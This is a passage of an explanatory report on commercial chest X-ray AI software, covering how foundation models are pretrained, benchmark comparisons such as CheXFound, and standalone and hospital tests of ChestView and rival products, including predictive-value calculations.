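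The figure of 2.8 million is believable given the company's other figures, and if anything looks modest. On its *ChestView* product page, Gleamer claims more than 60 million examinations a year across all its products, at over 3,500 sites, so the chest X-ray product would account for less than 5% of the total. DeepHealth (2026) reported managing more than 17 million procedures in the second quarter of 2026, after it had absorbed Gleamer. These numbers all come from the seller, though, so they show only that its statements are roughly consistent.

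Two products with the "same underlying model" can still differ in the last layers of the network, the fine-tuning data and the operating points, all of which affect where the boxes appear. According to Gleamer's page, the European product automatically measures heart size relative to the chest in patients over 15, whereas the US clearance for version 1.0 covered only adults and didn't include this measurement. It is unclear whether all 2.8 million examinations go through the foundation model, because DeepHealth gives the total for the product and some hospitals may have been running an older version for part of the year.

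Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of how well the software works. A program that missed a third of all nodules could process just as many images, and most of the misses would go unnoticed unless someone followed up the patients. Still, heavy use is some evidence of quality, because running software on thousands of images a day from many makes of X-ray machine probably exposes its cruder faults, such as crashing on an unusual file or putting boxes on pacemakers. Customers who found it useless might also have stopped paying, although hospitals often keep software for the length of a contract.

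For these examinations to count as evidence, DeepHealth would need to report them by software version and compare a random sample of the results with later CT scans or diagnoses. Even a few thousand cases checked this way, ideally by the hospitals themselves, would be better evidence than the other 2.8 million.

### A Medicare payment and a plan for X-ray machines

In August 2026 Aidoc announced that Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, would pay hospitals extra for using CARE Multi-Triage CT Body. The payments began on 1 October and can continue for three years, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). They cover eligible inpatients in traditional Medicare and are meant to offset the cost of adopting a new technology.

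The decision may not be an endorsement of the software's medical value. Medicare normally asks for evidence of substantial clinical improvement before it grants such a payment, but its rules have allowed devices with a breakthrough designation to qualify without it. Aidoc's product has that designation, so it may well have qualified that way. The payment shows that a foundation-model product can earn hospitals some money in its first years, which will probably increase its use. The payment doesn't cover Chest XRay, and a similar one would do little for RadNet's own centres, which treat outpatients.

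DeepHealth's plan with GE HealthCare is at a much earlier stage. The companies have worked together since 2024, at first on breast cancer, and some of the resulting products are on sale, such as DeepHealth's thyroid software for GE HealthCare's ultrasound machines. According to Imaging Technology News, GE HealthCare said on 1 December 2026 only that the two would be "exploring" AI on the X-ray machine itself. It announced no product, date or test results, and it didn't name Chest XRay. GE HealthCare has also trained its own X-ray foundation model for research, described in its *Latest advances in Research*, so the software on the machine could be based on a different model from DeepHealth's.

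Running the AI on the X-ray machine could help patients, because a technologist might learn of a possible collapsed lung while the patient is still in the room, instead of a doctor seeing the software's box on the image hours later. But a clearance for detection doesn't cover triage, so DeepHealth would need another clearance before the machine could alert staff. Hospitals would also need to know how often the alerts were false.

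## Laboratory experiments: what pretraining on many X-rays adds

DeepHealth has disclosed very little about the foundation model in Chest XRay. According to the announcement in Imaging Technology News, the model learns "visual patterns and relationships" from chest X-ray images. The company doesn't seem to have published how many images it used, where they came from, what type of network it trained or how it turned that network into software that draws boxes. Gleamer probably filed for clearance several months before RadNet bought it, so the images may not have come from RadNet's centres.

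Other groups have described similar models in much more detail. Their experiments show how pretraining works and roughly how much it can help. Chest XRay may work differently, and none of the scores below come from it.

### Learning from images alone

Self-supervised pretraining derives the training task from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. One widely used method is DINOv2, which Meta developed for everyday photographs. Microsoft used it to train a chest X-ray model called RAD-DINO, and Zefan Yang and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute used it to train CheXFound, described in *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration*. The settings below are CheXFound's.

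Training starts by cutting a radiograph into square patches. CheXFound's patches are 16 pixels on a side, so a 512-by-512-pixel image gives 1,024 patches. The network, a vision transformer, turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it in the context of the rest of the image. It also produces one list that summarizes the whole image.

Next, the program takes two large crops and eight small ones from the same radiograph. A small crop might contain only the lower corner of the left lung.

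Two copies of the network, called the teacher and the student, then process the views. The teacher gets only the large crops, while the student gets all ten views. The program also hides between 10% and 50% of the patches in a large crop from the student. The student is trained to match its summary of one view to the teacher's summary of another, and to match its description of each hidden patch to that of the teacher, which received the patch. To match the teacher on the corner of the left lung, the student has to learn what usually lies around it, such as the dome of the diaphragm and the edge of the heart.

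To measure the match, each network spreads a total of 1 over a long list of categories, often tens of thousands of them. Nobody defines these categories, and they needn't correspond to diseases. The loss for one pair of views is

*L* = −∑ₖ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

Here *L* is the loss, *k* is the number of a category, and ∑ₖ means the sum over all categories. *p*ₖ is the share that the teacher gives to category *k*, *q*ₖ is the student's share, and log is the natural logarithm. For example, if the teacher's shares for three categories are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.84. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to 0.64, the lowest possible value for these teacher shares. Training changes the student's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) a little at a time to reduce the loss. CheXFound's total loss is the loss for the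 summaries plus three times the loss for the hidden patches.

The teacher doesn't learn from the loss. Instead, after every step, its weights move slightly toward the student's:

*θ*ₜ ← *m* *θ*ₜ + (1 − *m*) *θ*ₛ

*θ*ₜ stands for the teacher's weights and *θ*ₛ for the student's. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the value on the left. The momentum *m* is a number between 0 and 1, and CheXFound uses 0.994. At each step, each new teacher weight is 99.4% its old value and 0.6% the student's, so about half of the teacher comes from the student's last 115 steps. This moving average gives the student a steadier target than its own latest version would.

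The two networks could agree perfectly without learning anything if both always gave the same answer, whatever the image. Methods of this type prevent that by adjusting the teacher's output so that no single category always scores highest.

Each of CheXFound's pretraining runs took two to four days on one server with eight graphics processors. A university laboratory or a small company could easily afford this, although Aidoc has said that foundation models require vast resources.

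### Learning from reports

Hospitals usually have a radiologist's report for each radiograph, and many research models learn from the two together. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a comparison of chest X-ray foundation models, gives BioViL and CheXzero as examples. In the usual method, one network converts the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. Training makes the lists more similar for a radiograph and its own report, and less similar for mismatched pairs. A user can then type the name of a finding and measure how closely an image matches it, without any labelled examples.

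Radiologists don't write reports just to describe a single image. A report may say that an effusion is smaller than last week, which nobody could tell from today's radiograph alone. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis* (2024) calls this mismatch between reports and images a central problem for medical models that learn from text, and adds that reporting rules differ between countries. The paper's model, RayDINO, learned from about 873,000 radiographs in four public collections, without any text. The journal version, *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, also argues against training on labels, because a network trained that way tends to extract only the minimum needed for its task.

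Reports still contain a lot of useful information. In the CheXFound experiments, Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero by matching images directly with text. On five common findings, its average AUC was 0.888, close to the 0.886 of a conventional network trained on about 191,000 labelled images. But its AUC fell to 0.668 on a broader set of 40 findings, and on lung nodules it was 0.530, barely better than guessing. The nodule test had only 50 images, so that figure is very uncertain. The pattern would make sense, though, if a model trained on reports learns most about the conditions that radiologists mention often.

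DeepHealth's description mentions only images, which suggests that it used a method like DINOv2, but a short announcement could easily leave out the reports. Hall quotes Sham Sokka describing the model as a platform for "intelligent interactive experiences." If "interactive" means asking questions in words, the remark suggests that the model also learned from reports. This is weak evidence, though, because a company can connect a language model to an image-only network later.

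### Following one nodule to its box

To make a pretrained network draw boxes, developers add a detection head, a smaller network that turns the descriptions of the patches into boxes and labels. They train the head on radiographs on which radiologists have drawn boxes.

Suppose a radiograph covering 37 cm each way shows a nodule 15 mm across in the right lung. According to *Model card for RAD-DINO*, the model turns an image into a grid of 37 by 37 squares, with 768 numbers for each. Each square here is 1 cm across, so the nodule lies over about four of them. If pretraining has worked, the numbers for those four squares differ from those for ordinary lung, but nothing in them corresponds to the word "nodule" yet.

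The head learns that connection from the labelled boxes. For each promising region, it estimates a category, a score and the positions of the box's four edges. When it gives the nodule a low score or puts an edge in the wrong place, training adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

The developer also has to decide whether training may change the pretrained network. If the network stays frozen, only the head learns, which takes less computation and is less likely to go wrong with a few hundred examples. But a frozen network may produce almost the same numbers for a nodule behind a rib as for the rib alone, and then no head can find the nodule. Fine-tuning the whole network can fix this if there are enough boxes to train on, but developers can't do it when the model's owner keeps the network private. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, a study of demographic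 bias, examined one such model, whose owner lets outsiders only send in images and receive the numbers.

Researchers test the finished detector by comparing its box with the radiologist's. The usual measure is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 20 mm squares and the software's is 5 mm off to one side, they share 300 square millimetres and cover 500, so the overlap score is 0.6. If it is 10 mm off, the score is 0.33. Many tests require at least 0.5, so the second box would count as a miss, although it would probably still lead a doctor to the nodule. For a large effusion with a box 100 mm on a side, the same 10 mm error gives a score of 0.82. An overlap rule is therefore much stricter for nodules than for large effusions, and localization scores are hard to compare unless the tests used the same rule.

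The last step is choosing the operating point, which is the threshold score for drawing a box. The head might give the nodule a score of 72 and a harmless crossing of two ribs a score of 41. The doctor would then see one box with a threshold of 50 and two boxes with a threshold of 40.

Image resolution matters a lot for a nodule this small. Yang and colleagues pretrained CheXFound at several resolutions and found that going from 224 to 512 pixels raised its AUC for nodules by 0.358. The gain was between 0.033 and 0.107 on the four other collections, none of which tested for nodules. At 224 pixels, each of CheXFound's patches would cover more than 2.6 cm of this patient's chest, so the nodule would fill only part of one patch. Training at 512 pixels from the start didn't produce useful features, so the researchers trained at 224 first and continued from there.

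### CheXFound against other networks

Yang and colleagues compared CheXFound with other foundation models and with a conventional network. They collected 1,005,733 front and side radiographs from 13 public datasets. The largest were CheXpert from Stanford, with about 224,000 images, and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, with about 207,000. These figures and the results below are from the first version of the paper. A revision in June 2025 gives about 987,000 images from 12 datasets, and Yang and colleagues published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* that December.

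The researchers kept the pretrained network frozen and trained a small classification head on top. For each finding, the head learns which image patches to give weight to and combines them with the summary of the whole image. It predicts whether the finding is present but doesn't draw boxes around it.

The comparison models included RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on five of the same datasets as CheXFound, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers then trained all of ConvNeXt's weights on the labelled radiographs for each task, which makes it the study's closest equivalent to a task-specific model. In the table, RAD-DINO has the same kind of head as CheXFound, except in the last two rows, where the paper doesn't specify the comparison models' heads. All scores are AUCs.

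| Task and collection | Labelled training images | Test images | CheXFound | RAD-DINO | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 findings, CXR-LT 24 | 207,096 | 51,775 | 0.830 | 0.723 | 0.761 |
| Five findings, CheXpert | 191,027 | 518 | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Tuberculosis, Shenzhen | 463 | 134 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Tuberculosis, Montgomery | 96 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.670 |
| Lung nodules, JSRT | 171 | 50 | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.608 |
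| Cardiovascular risk, PLCO | 133,543 | 38,058 | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.714 |
| Death from any cause, PLCO | 133,543 | 38,058 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.745 |

CheXFound came first in every row. The 40-finding test is the most informative because it is large and includes rare conditions. CheXFound also led there on a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all thresholds. It scored 0.252, against 0.173 for RAD-DINO and 0.170 for ConvNeXt, and its advantage held for findings present in fewer than 1% of images. A score of 0.252 still means that, very roughly, three in four of the findings it flagged were wrong.

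The results with few labels look very strong, especially for nodules, but the test sets are tiny. Montgomery has 28 test images. CheXFound ranked all of them correctly, and the paper gives a confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.0 for its perfect score. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the same 28 cases, so the score was perfect in every resample. The interval is therefore not evidence that the model would do as well on new cases.

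The paper's largest stated lead is on Montgomery, where CheXFound with a simpler head beat the "next best-performing" model by 42.9 points on a scale of 100. That comparison counts only the image-only models RAD-DINO and EVA-X as rivals. But CheXzero scored 0.970 in the same test, two points behind CheXFound's 0.990.

ConvNeXt did better than RAD-DINO in five of the seven rows, including both PLCO tasks, which use films from a large US cancer screening trial. The study therefore doesn't show that foundation models beat task-specific ones in general. A team that replaced a well-trained conventional network with a foundation model could have ended up with a worse product, depending on which model it picked and how it adapted it.

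Yang and colleagues describe the last five rows as tests on outside data because none of those images were in the pretraining set. But they trained a new head on part of each collection before testing on the rest. The results therefore show that the pretrained features adapt well to a new source of images. Using Chest XRay in a hospital is a harder test, because nobody first retrains the software on that hospital's radiographs.

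The paper's cleanest experiment changes only the pretraining data and keeps the same type of network. Going from the 207,000 MIMIC-CXR images to the full million raised the AUC by 0.035 on the 40 findings, 0.034 on CheXpert and 0.038 on Shenzhen. The gain for nodules was 0.307, but that figure is uncertain because it rests on 50 test images. More chest X-rays seem to help, but the extra images also came from many more hospitals and countries, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from quantity and how much from variety.

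### When labels are plentiful

DeepHealth probably trained its nodule detector on many more than 171 images. Companies in this business have years of labelled radiographs, and Qure.ai told the FDA that its training set had about 2.5 million scans. For a product, the relevant question is how much pretraining adds when training data is already plentiful.

CheXFound's lead over ConvNeXt in the table is 0.087 to 0.367 in the three rows with fewer than 500 training images, and 0.022 to 0.069 in the four rows with more than 130,000. The tasks differ between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training-set size, but other experiments show the same pattern. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) used an image generator to make artificial chest X-rays, pretrained classifiers on them, and then fine-tuned each classifier on varying amounts of real data. Pretraining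 on the artificial X-rays beat pretraining on everyday photographs at every amount, and for specific diseases the advantage was largest when there was least real data.

*Chest X-ray Bench* compares 43 classifiers on CheXpert and is a useful check because its developer has no foundation model to promote. On 668 radiologist-labelled radiographs, RAD-DINO reached an average AUC of 0.903 and a ConvNeXt reached 0.888. In the CheXFound study, ConvNeXt was instead ahead on CheXpert by 0.002. The two studies probably adapted the models differently, which can easily matter as much as the pretraining.

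The developer also averaged the scores of three networks of different types, which together reached 0.912, about 0.009 higher than the best single model. Pretraining on chest X-rays is therefore one of several ways to improve a good conventional detector by around a hundredth. Gains of this size are also hard to measure. A weighted average of six models beat the best single one by 0.010, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.019.

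Differences between foundation models can be just as small. *Empirical Analysis of Scaling Vision Foundation Models for Chest X-rays* introduced CXformer, which averaged 0.879 over three datasets, against 0.873 for RAD-DINO, with 46% less computing in pretraining. The researchers achieved this mostly by changing the training recipe, such as how it adjusts the teacher's output. These changes raised a small version's score on CheXpert from 0.805 to 0.833, and making the network four times larger then added less than 0.01. CheXFound did improve consistently with size, but its larger version was bigger than both CXformer versions. Shin, Marshall and Komorowski compared frozen features from two other large models using the same simple classifier and found that one was only slightly better on most tasks.

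These results suggest that pretraining might add one to a few hundredths of AUC for a common finding when there are already plenty of labels. On CheXpert, going from 0.886 to 0.908 means the model ranks a healthy patient above a sick one in 9.2% of pairs instead of 11.4%, or about a fifth fewer errors. The gain may be larger for findings that are rare even in a company's archive. Among Chest XRay's four categories, mediastinal and hilar abnormalities seem the most likely to benefit, since they include uncommon tumours. The claim of faster development is also most plausible for rare findings, because a company may have only a few hundred examples of them.

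### From correct answers to correct boxes

Nearly all of these experiments measure how well networks classify whole images, and a better classifier doesn't necessarily draw better boxes. A network can correctly classify an X-ray as showing a pneumothorax by detecting the drainage tube a doctor has already inserted, and its box might then surround the tube.

Yang and colleagues checked where CheXFound's head drew its information from. They mapped the patches with the most weight for five findings, in 25 radiographs each, and judged the maps by eye. The maps mostly fell in sensible places, such as across both lungs for edema, but they were incomplete. For an enlarged heart, they covered only the parts of the heart on either side of the spine. Some maps for pleural effusion covered the lower edge of the lung and left out the rest of the fluid. A box around such a map would be in roughly the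 right area, but it could easily fail a test that required half the area to overlap. The researchers calculated no overlap scores, so CheXFound's excellent nodule result measures how well it tells whether an image contains a nodule, not how well it locates the nodule.

There is still reason to expect pretraining to help with drawing boxes. The hidden-patch task trains the network on small regions as well as whole images. When Yang and colleagues replaced a head that used only the summary with one that also used the patches, the AUC rose from 0.856 to 0.975 for nodules and by 0.010 to 0.032 on the other collections in that comparison. The patch descriptions evidently contained information about small findings that the summary had lost, and a detection head uses the same kind of descriptions. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) also combines training on whole images with training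 on patches, and its 20 test tasks include localization.

The main obstacle to better evidence is a shortage of X-rays with boxes drawn around the disease. A label for a whole image can come from the text of a report, but a radiologist has to draw each box by hand. *Anatomy-Structured Hierarchical MIL for Weakly-Supervised Thoracic Disease Detection in Chest X-rays* (2026), a study of how to locate disease without training on boxes, uses a well-known public collection of 107,010 radiographs. Only 880 of them have boxes, with a total of 984 boxes across eight diseases. The researchers used half of those images for validation, which left an average of roughly 60 boxes per disease for the test. For comparison, they also trained a conventional detector on 432 images with boxes.

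Public experiments use so few boxes that they provide only limited evidence about a commercial detector, whose makers may have paid radiologists to draw tens of thousands. Pretraining could matter more for detection than for classification, because boxes are much scarcer than labels, but it could matter less if a company has already bought enough boxes. A convincing experiment would train two detectors on the same large set of boxes, one starting from a chest X-ray foundation model and the other from a model pretrained on everyday photographs, and compare their overlap scores for each finding.

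### Test images in the training data

Developers pretrain foundation models on most of the large public X-ray collections, and researchers then test the models on images from the same collections. If the pretraining data included the test images, the scores may be too high. This inflation is smaller than it would be with supervised training, because self-supervised pretraining doesn't use the diagnostic labels. But the foundation model will still have learned to represent those particular images, unlike the conventional model it is compared with.

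Yang and colleagues left the test images of CXR-LT 24 and CheXpert out of pretraining, and used no images from Shenzhen, Montgomery or JSRT. The revised image count is also consistent with removing VinDr-CXR, a collection of 18,000 images. If they did remove it, they may have wanted to keep it for testing, since it is one of the few public collections with boxes drawn by radiologists.

CheXFound's pretraining left out the images used in the 40-finding test but included about 207,000 others from the same collection, MIMIC-CXR. CheXFound had therefore already learned what that hospital's machines, patients and image settings usually look like. This familiarity may explain part of its lead, which might shrink at a hospital that contributed nothing to pretraining. It can't explain the whole lead, because RAD-DINO had the same advantage and still did worse than ConvNeXt.

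Chest XRay carries an equivalent risk with private data, because its makers could have pretrained the model on millions of unlabelled radiographs from customers and later drawn test cases from some of the same hospitals, or even the same patients. Keeping pretraining and test data separate is harder than with a conventional model, since the developers have to check the whole pretraining archive and not just the labelled part. The FDA would normally expect the test data to be independent of the training data, and a 510(k) summary often briefly explains how the company ensured this. For Chest XRay, it is unclear whether that separation covered the pretraining images, and whether it was by image, patient or hospital.

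## Tests of the software alone on stored X-rays

DeepHealth doesn't seem to have published any accuracy figures for Chest XRay. Neither its announcement in Imaging Technology News nor Hall's report of the clearance seems to include a sensitivity, a specificity or an AUC. The nearest substitutes are the results Gleamer gave the FDA for ChestView US 1.0, and tests that hospitals have run on Gleamer's European product and its rivals. All of them used earlier models, and the new one may do better or worse.

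### Building a standalone test

In a standalone test, the software reads stored radiographs without a clinician, and the testers compare its output with answers they have already settled. The test can cover thousands of patients at little cost, but the result depends heavily on decisions the testers make before they start. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) describes those decisions in unusual detail. It compares two commercial programs, which it calls vendor A and vendor B, at a university hospital in Ankara.

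The researchers used consecutive radiographs, so nobody could select only easy ones. But they kept only patients who also had a chest CT within 14 days, or within two days for findings that change quickly, such as a pneumothorax. This left 1,707 radiographs. Doctors usually order a CT because something is worrying or unclear, so these patients were probably sicker than average.

For the reference standard, radiologists looked for abnormalities on the CT and then judged whether each one could be seen on the X-ray. They found 783 nodules on CT and counted 588 as invisible on the X-ray. The researchers treated every nodule under 6 mm as invisible, which accounts for 433. The other 155 were larger but didn't show, for example because they lay behind the heart or a bone.

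The researchers left all 588 out of the sensitivity calculation, which can raise the result considerably. Suppose a program marks 150 of the 195 visible nodules. Its sensitivity is 77%, but it has found only 43% of all nodules that measure 6 mm or more, visible or not. The higher figure is a fair measure of the software, which can't find what the image doesn't show, but a patient who wants to know whether a clear result rules out a nodule needs the lower one.

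The testers also decide whether success is scored by whole examination or by individual box. Suppose a patient has one nodule in each lung, and the software boxes the left nodule and a harmless crossing of two ribs. If the testers score whole examinations, this is one correct flag and no error. If they score boxes, the software has found one nodule, missed the other and made a false mark. Scoring by box is stricter, but specificity then has no natural definition, because there is no fixed number of places where a box could have appeared and didn't. Testers often report false marks per image instead.

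In *Independent evaluation of the accuracy of 5 artificial intelligence software*, radiologists checked by hand whether each program's mark was on the nodule. By that standard, each of the five programs found between 16 and 30 of the 48 nodules.

Testers should choose the operating point before they see any results. If they try many thresholds and report the best one, part of its advantage will come from quirks of those cases. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues left both programs at their makers' default settings.

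Last comes the confidence interval. For a sensitivity or specificity *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% interval extends on each side by roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and 100 nodules, the confidence interval extends about 0.08 each way. With 1,000 nodules, it extends 0.025. Gleamer used the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the test cases. Both this calculation and the bootstrap account only for chance in which patients ended up in the test. If the radiologists who set the reference standard missed the same difficult nodules as the software, the measured sensitivity will be too high, and the interval will not widen to reflect that error.

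### ChestView US on 3,884 examinations

The FDA's public summary includes Gleamer's standalone results for ChestView US. In the table, "any box" counts both dotted and solid boxes (the high-sensitivity operating point), and "solid box" counts only solid ones (the high-specificity operating point). Gleamer scored each examination as a whole.

| Finding | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity, any box | Specificity, any box | Sensitivity, solid box | Specificity, solid box |
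|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.930 (0.921–0.938) | 0.829 | 0.956 | 0.482 | 0.994 |
| Mediastinum/hila abnormality | 0.922 (0.910–0.934) | 0.793 | 0.975 | 0.535 | 0.992 |
| Consolidation | 0.952 (0.947–0.957) | 0.853 | 0.946 | 0.610 | 0.985 |
| Pleural space abnormality | 0.973 (0.970–0.975) | 0.892 | 0.965 | 0.870 | 0.975 |

These are good results, particularly for the pleural space. But the difference between the two kinds of box matters more in some rows than in others. Over a third of patients with a nodule get only a dotted box, so a doctor who learned to ignore dotted boxes would lose much of the software's benefit. For the pleural space, the two thresholds are nearly the same, and only about 2% of patients with air or fluid there get just a dotted box.

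The pleural result also combines effusion and pneumothorax, which differ greatly in urgency. If nine in ten of the pleural cases were effusions, software that found 95% of the effusions but only 37% of the pneumothoraces would still have a sensitivity of 0.892. Gleamer's summary has no separate figures for the two conditions.

Gleamer describes the cases as representative of the patients the software is meant for, but doesn't explain where they came from or who set the reference standard. It doesn't give the number of nodules either, though the interval formula allows a rough estimate. The interval around the nodule sensitivity of 0.829 (0.801 to 0.860) suggests about 600 patients with nodules, and the one around 0.482 suggests nearly 1,000. So between 16% and 25% of the cases probably contained a nodule.

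That is far more than in ordinary practice. At a Swiss hospital where researchers compared routine reports with ChestView, radiologists reported nodules in 7 of 279 examinations. The extra cases could inflate the sensitivity if their nodules are easier to see than usual, and the summary does not give the nodules' sizes.

### The same figures for 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs ChestView US on 1,000 examinations and 30 of the patients have a nodule, a share close to the Swiss one. The published figures then give roughly these results:

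| | Any box | Solid box only |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules found, of 30 | 25 | 14 |
| Nodules missed | 5 | 16 |
| False flags, of 970 | 43 | 6 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 71% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.5% | 98.4% |

The positive predictive value (PPV) follows from the sensitivity *Se*, the specificity *Sp* and the prevalence *P*, the share of patients who have a nodule:

PPV = (*Se* × *P*) / (*Se* × *P* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *P*))

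For any box, the PPV is 0.0249 / (0.0249 + 0.0427), or 37%. If 20% of examinations had nodules, as may have been true in Gleamer's test, the same software would have a PPV of 82%. If 1% did, the PPV would be 16%.

The PPV of a dotted box on its own is lower than either figure in the table. About 10 patients with a nodule and 37 without one would get only a dotted box, so a little over a fifth of these flags would be right, compared with seven in ten for solid boxes. Distinguishing solid from dotted boxes is therefore useful to doctors, provided they know how much less reliable the dotted ones are.

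The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who have no nodule. The result of 99.5% is high partly because 97% of all the patients have no nodule. An unflagged patient has about a 0.5% chance of having a nodule, compared with 3% for all the patients.

These calculations use the published figures as if they were exact. The interval for the specificity gives a range of 36 to 50 false flags, and a hospital with different patients or X-ray machines could have fewer or more.

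### False marks on a normal examination

A doctor gets the boxes for all four categories together, so the total number of false alarms matters more than the number for nodules. If false marks in the four categories are independent of each other, the chance that a normal examination gets at least one is

1 − (0.956 × 0.975 × 0.946 × 0.965) = 0.149

or about one in seven. For solid boxes, the same calculation gives 5.3%, or one in 19.

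It is doubtful that false marks occur independently. A patient who was lying at an angle or hadn't breathed in fully can have several areas that look abnormal, and false marks would then cluster on the same images. If they clustered as much as possible, 5.4% of normal examinations would have at least one false mark. If no two fell on the same image, 15.8% would. The estimate of 15% is therefore close to the upper limit that the published specificities allow.

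It may also be too high because Gleamer measured the specificity for nodules on everyone without a nodule, including patients with pneumonia or an effusion, and software seems to put more false marks on diseased lungs than on healthy ones. In a Danish study of four commercial programs, specificity for airspace disease, which includes consolidation, was 85% to 96% on radiographs with at most one finding, according to Physician's Weekly. It was 27% to 69% on radiographs with four or more findings.

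### Seven products and 72 lung cancers

A hospital can't tell from a company's own test whether a rival's software would do better, because each company picks its own cases and reference standard. Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in England and colleagues ran seven commercial products on the same 5,235 radiographs and published the results in the journal *Radiology* in May 2026. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) lists the versions tested, including version 1.5 of Gleamer's European ChestView.

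The case selection is a strength of *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection*. The radiographs came from consecutive adults referred by their family doctors for any reason, with one image per patient. The researchers took the diagnoses from the hospital's lung cancer team, whose records continued for several months after the last X-ray. The team had confirmed cancer in 1.6% of the patients, including 72 (1.4% of all patients) with a tumour visible on the radiograph in retrospect.

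The table compares the products with the radiologists' original reports for those 72 cancers. The product with the lowest or highest value may differ from row to row. The radiologists' two predictive values follow from their published sensitivity and specificity.

| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
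| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.7% | 99.7% | about 99.4% |
| Accuracy | 58.7% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

The products found between 15 and 56 of the 72 cancers. With so few cancers, each product's sensitivity is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the 57-point gap between the best and worst products.

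Some of the spread comes from where the makers set their thresholds, since a product that flags two patients in five will catch more cancers. But the products also differ in how well they recognize cancer. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 among the six products that supplied scores, and nine of the 15 possible pairs differed significantly.

The last two rows of the table are much less informative. Software that never marked anything would have had an accuracy and a negative predictive value of 98.6% in these patients. Neither the radiologists nor any of the seven products had an accuracy that high.

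The products also flagged different patients. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.24 for their agreement, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a hospital switched products, the new one would flag a substantially different set of patients, even if the average accuracy stayed the same.

A simple count of hits and misses would not show some of the errors. On one radiograph with a classic sign of cancer, three products marked nothing, and another outlined the right area but labelled it as a collapsed segment of lung. In a patient with a tumour at the root of the right lung, one product marked most of both lungs. The researchers chose these images as illustrations, so the images don't show how common such errors are.

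False alarms were the main drawback. Every product added some to the radiologists' own, from 10 to 2,039 depending on the product. If each had led to a CT scan, the extra scans would have cost between £1,200 and £244,000. That is a worst case, because a radiologist would normally overrule many of the flags. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (2023), Maiter, Hocking and colleagues also found a low positive predictive value in a similar population from the same region. Only 5.5% of the radiographs that one program flagged for nodules had a nodule in the radiologist's report.

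Published accounts of the comparison give the ranges without matching them to products, so it's unclear where Gleamer's ChestView ranked. The ranking itself also warrants caution. Hall notes that the images came from one hospital and one X-ray system. The products also use different labels, and the researchers had to decide which ones counted as a suspected tumour. That decision may have lowered the score of a product that puts cancers under a vaguer heading.

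The comparison with radiologists depends on the setting too. Three of the seven products found more of the cancers than were noted in the Sheffield reports, even though seven chest specialists had written 91% of those reports. In a Dutch-led study, *Comparison of commercial AI software performance* (2024), four of seven products beat the average human reader at finding nodules. But 144 of the 386 patients had nodules, a much higher share than in normal practice. The readers also had no clinical information and worked on an online research platform, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of seven AI algorithms offer better lung nodule detection*. They might have done better at their usual workstations with access to the patient's history.

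### ChestView in a Swiss hospital

The most direct outside check on Gleamer's figures is a study from Bern, *Novel Artificial Intelligence Chest X-ray Diagnostics*. Bosbach, Schoeni and colleagues compared ChestView and AZmed's Rayvolve with radiologists' routine reports on 279 consecutive examinations from March 2024 onward. They counted even doubtful marks as positive, so their ChestView results are most comparable to the result for any box in Gleamer's test.

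| Finding | Found, of those in the reports | False flags | Sensitivity in Bern | Specificity in Bern | Gleamer's US test (sensitivity, specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 5 of 7 | 25 of 272 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.829, 0.956 |
| Mediastinal mass | 4 of 8 | 24 of 271 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.793, 0.975 (with hila) |
| Consolidation | 61 of 97 | 31 of 182 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.853, 0.946 |
| Pleural effusion | 81 of 111 | 6 of 168 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.892, 0.965 (with pneumothorax) |
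| Pneumothorax | 8 of 14 | 4 of 265 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.892, 0.965 (with effusion) |

The sensitivities are all lower than Gleamer's. There are too few cases of nodules, masses and pneumothorax to conclude much, and the interval for nodule sensitivity runs from 0.36 to 0.92. For consolidation and effusion, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Only 5 of ChestView's 30 nodule flags were correct, a PPV of 17%. With Bern's specificities for all five findings, the false-mark calculation above would give about 35% instead of 15%.

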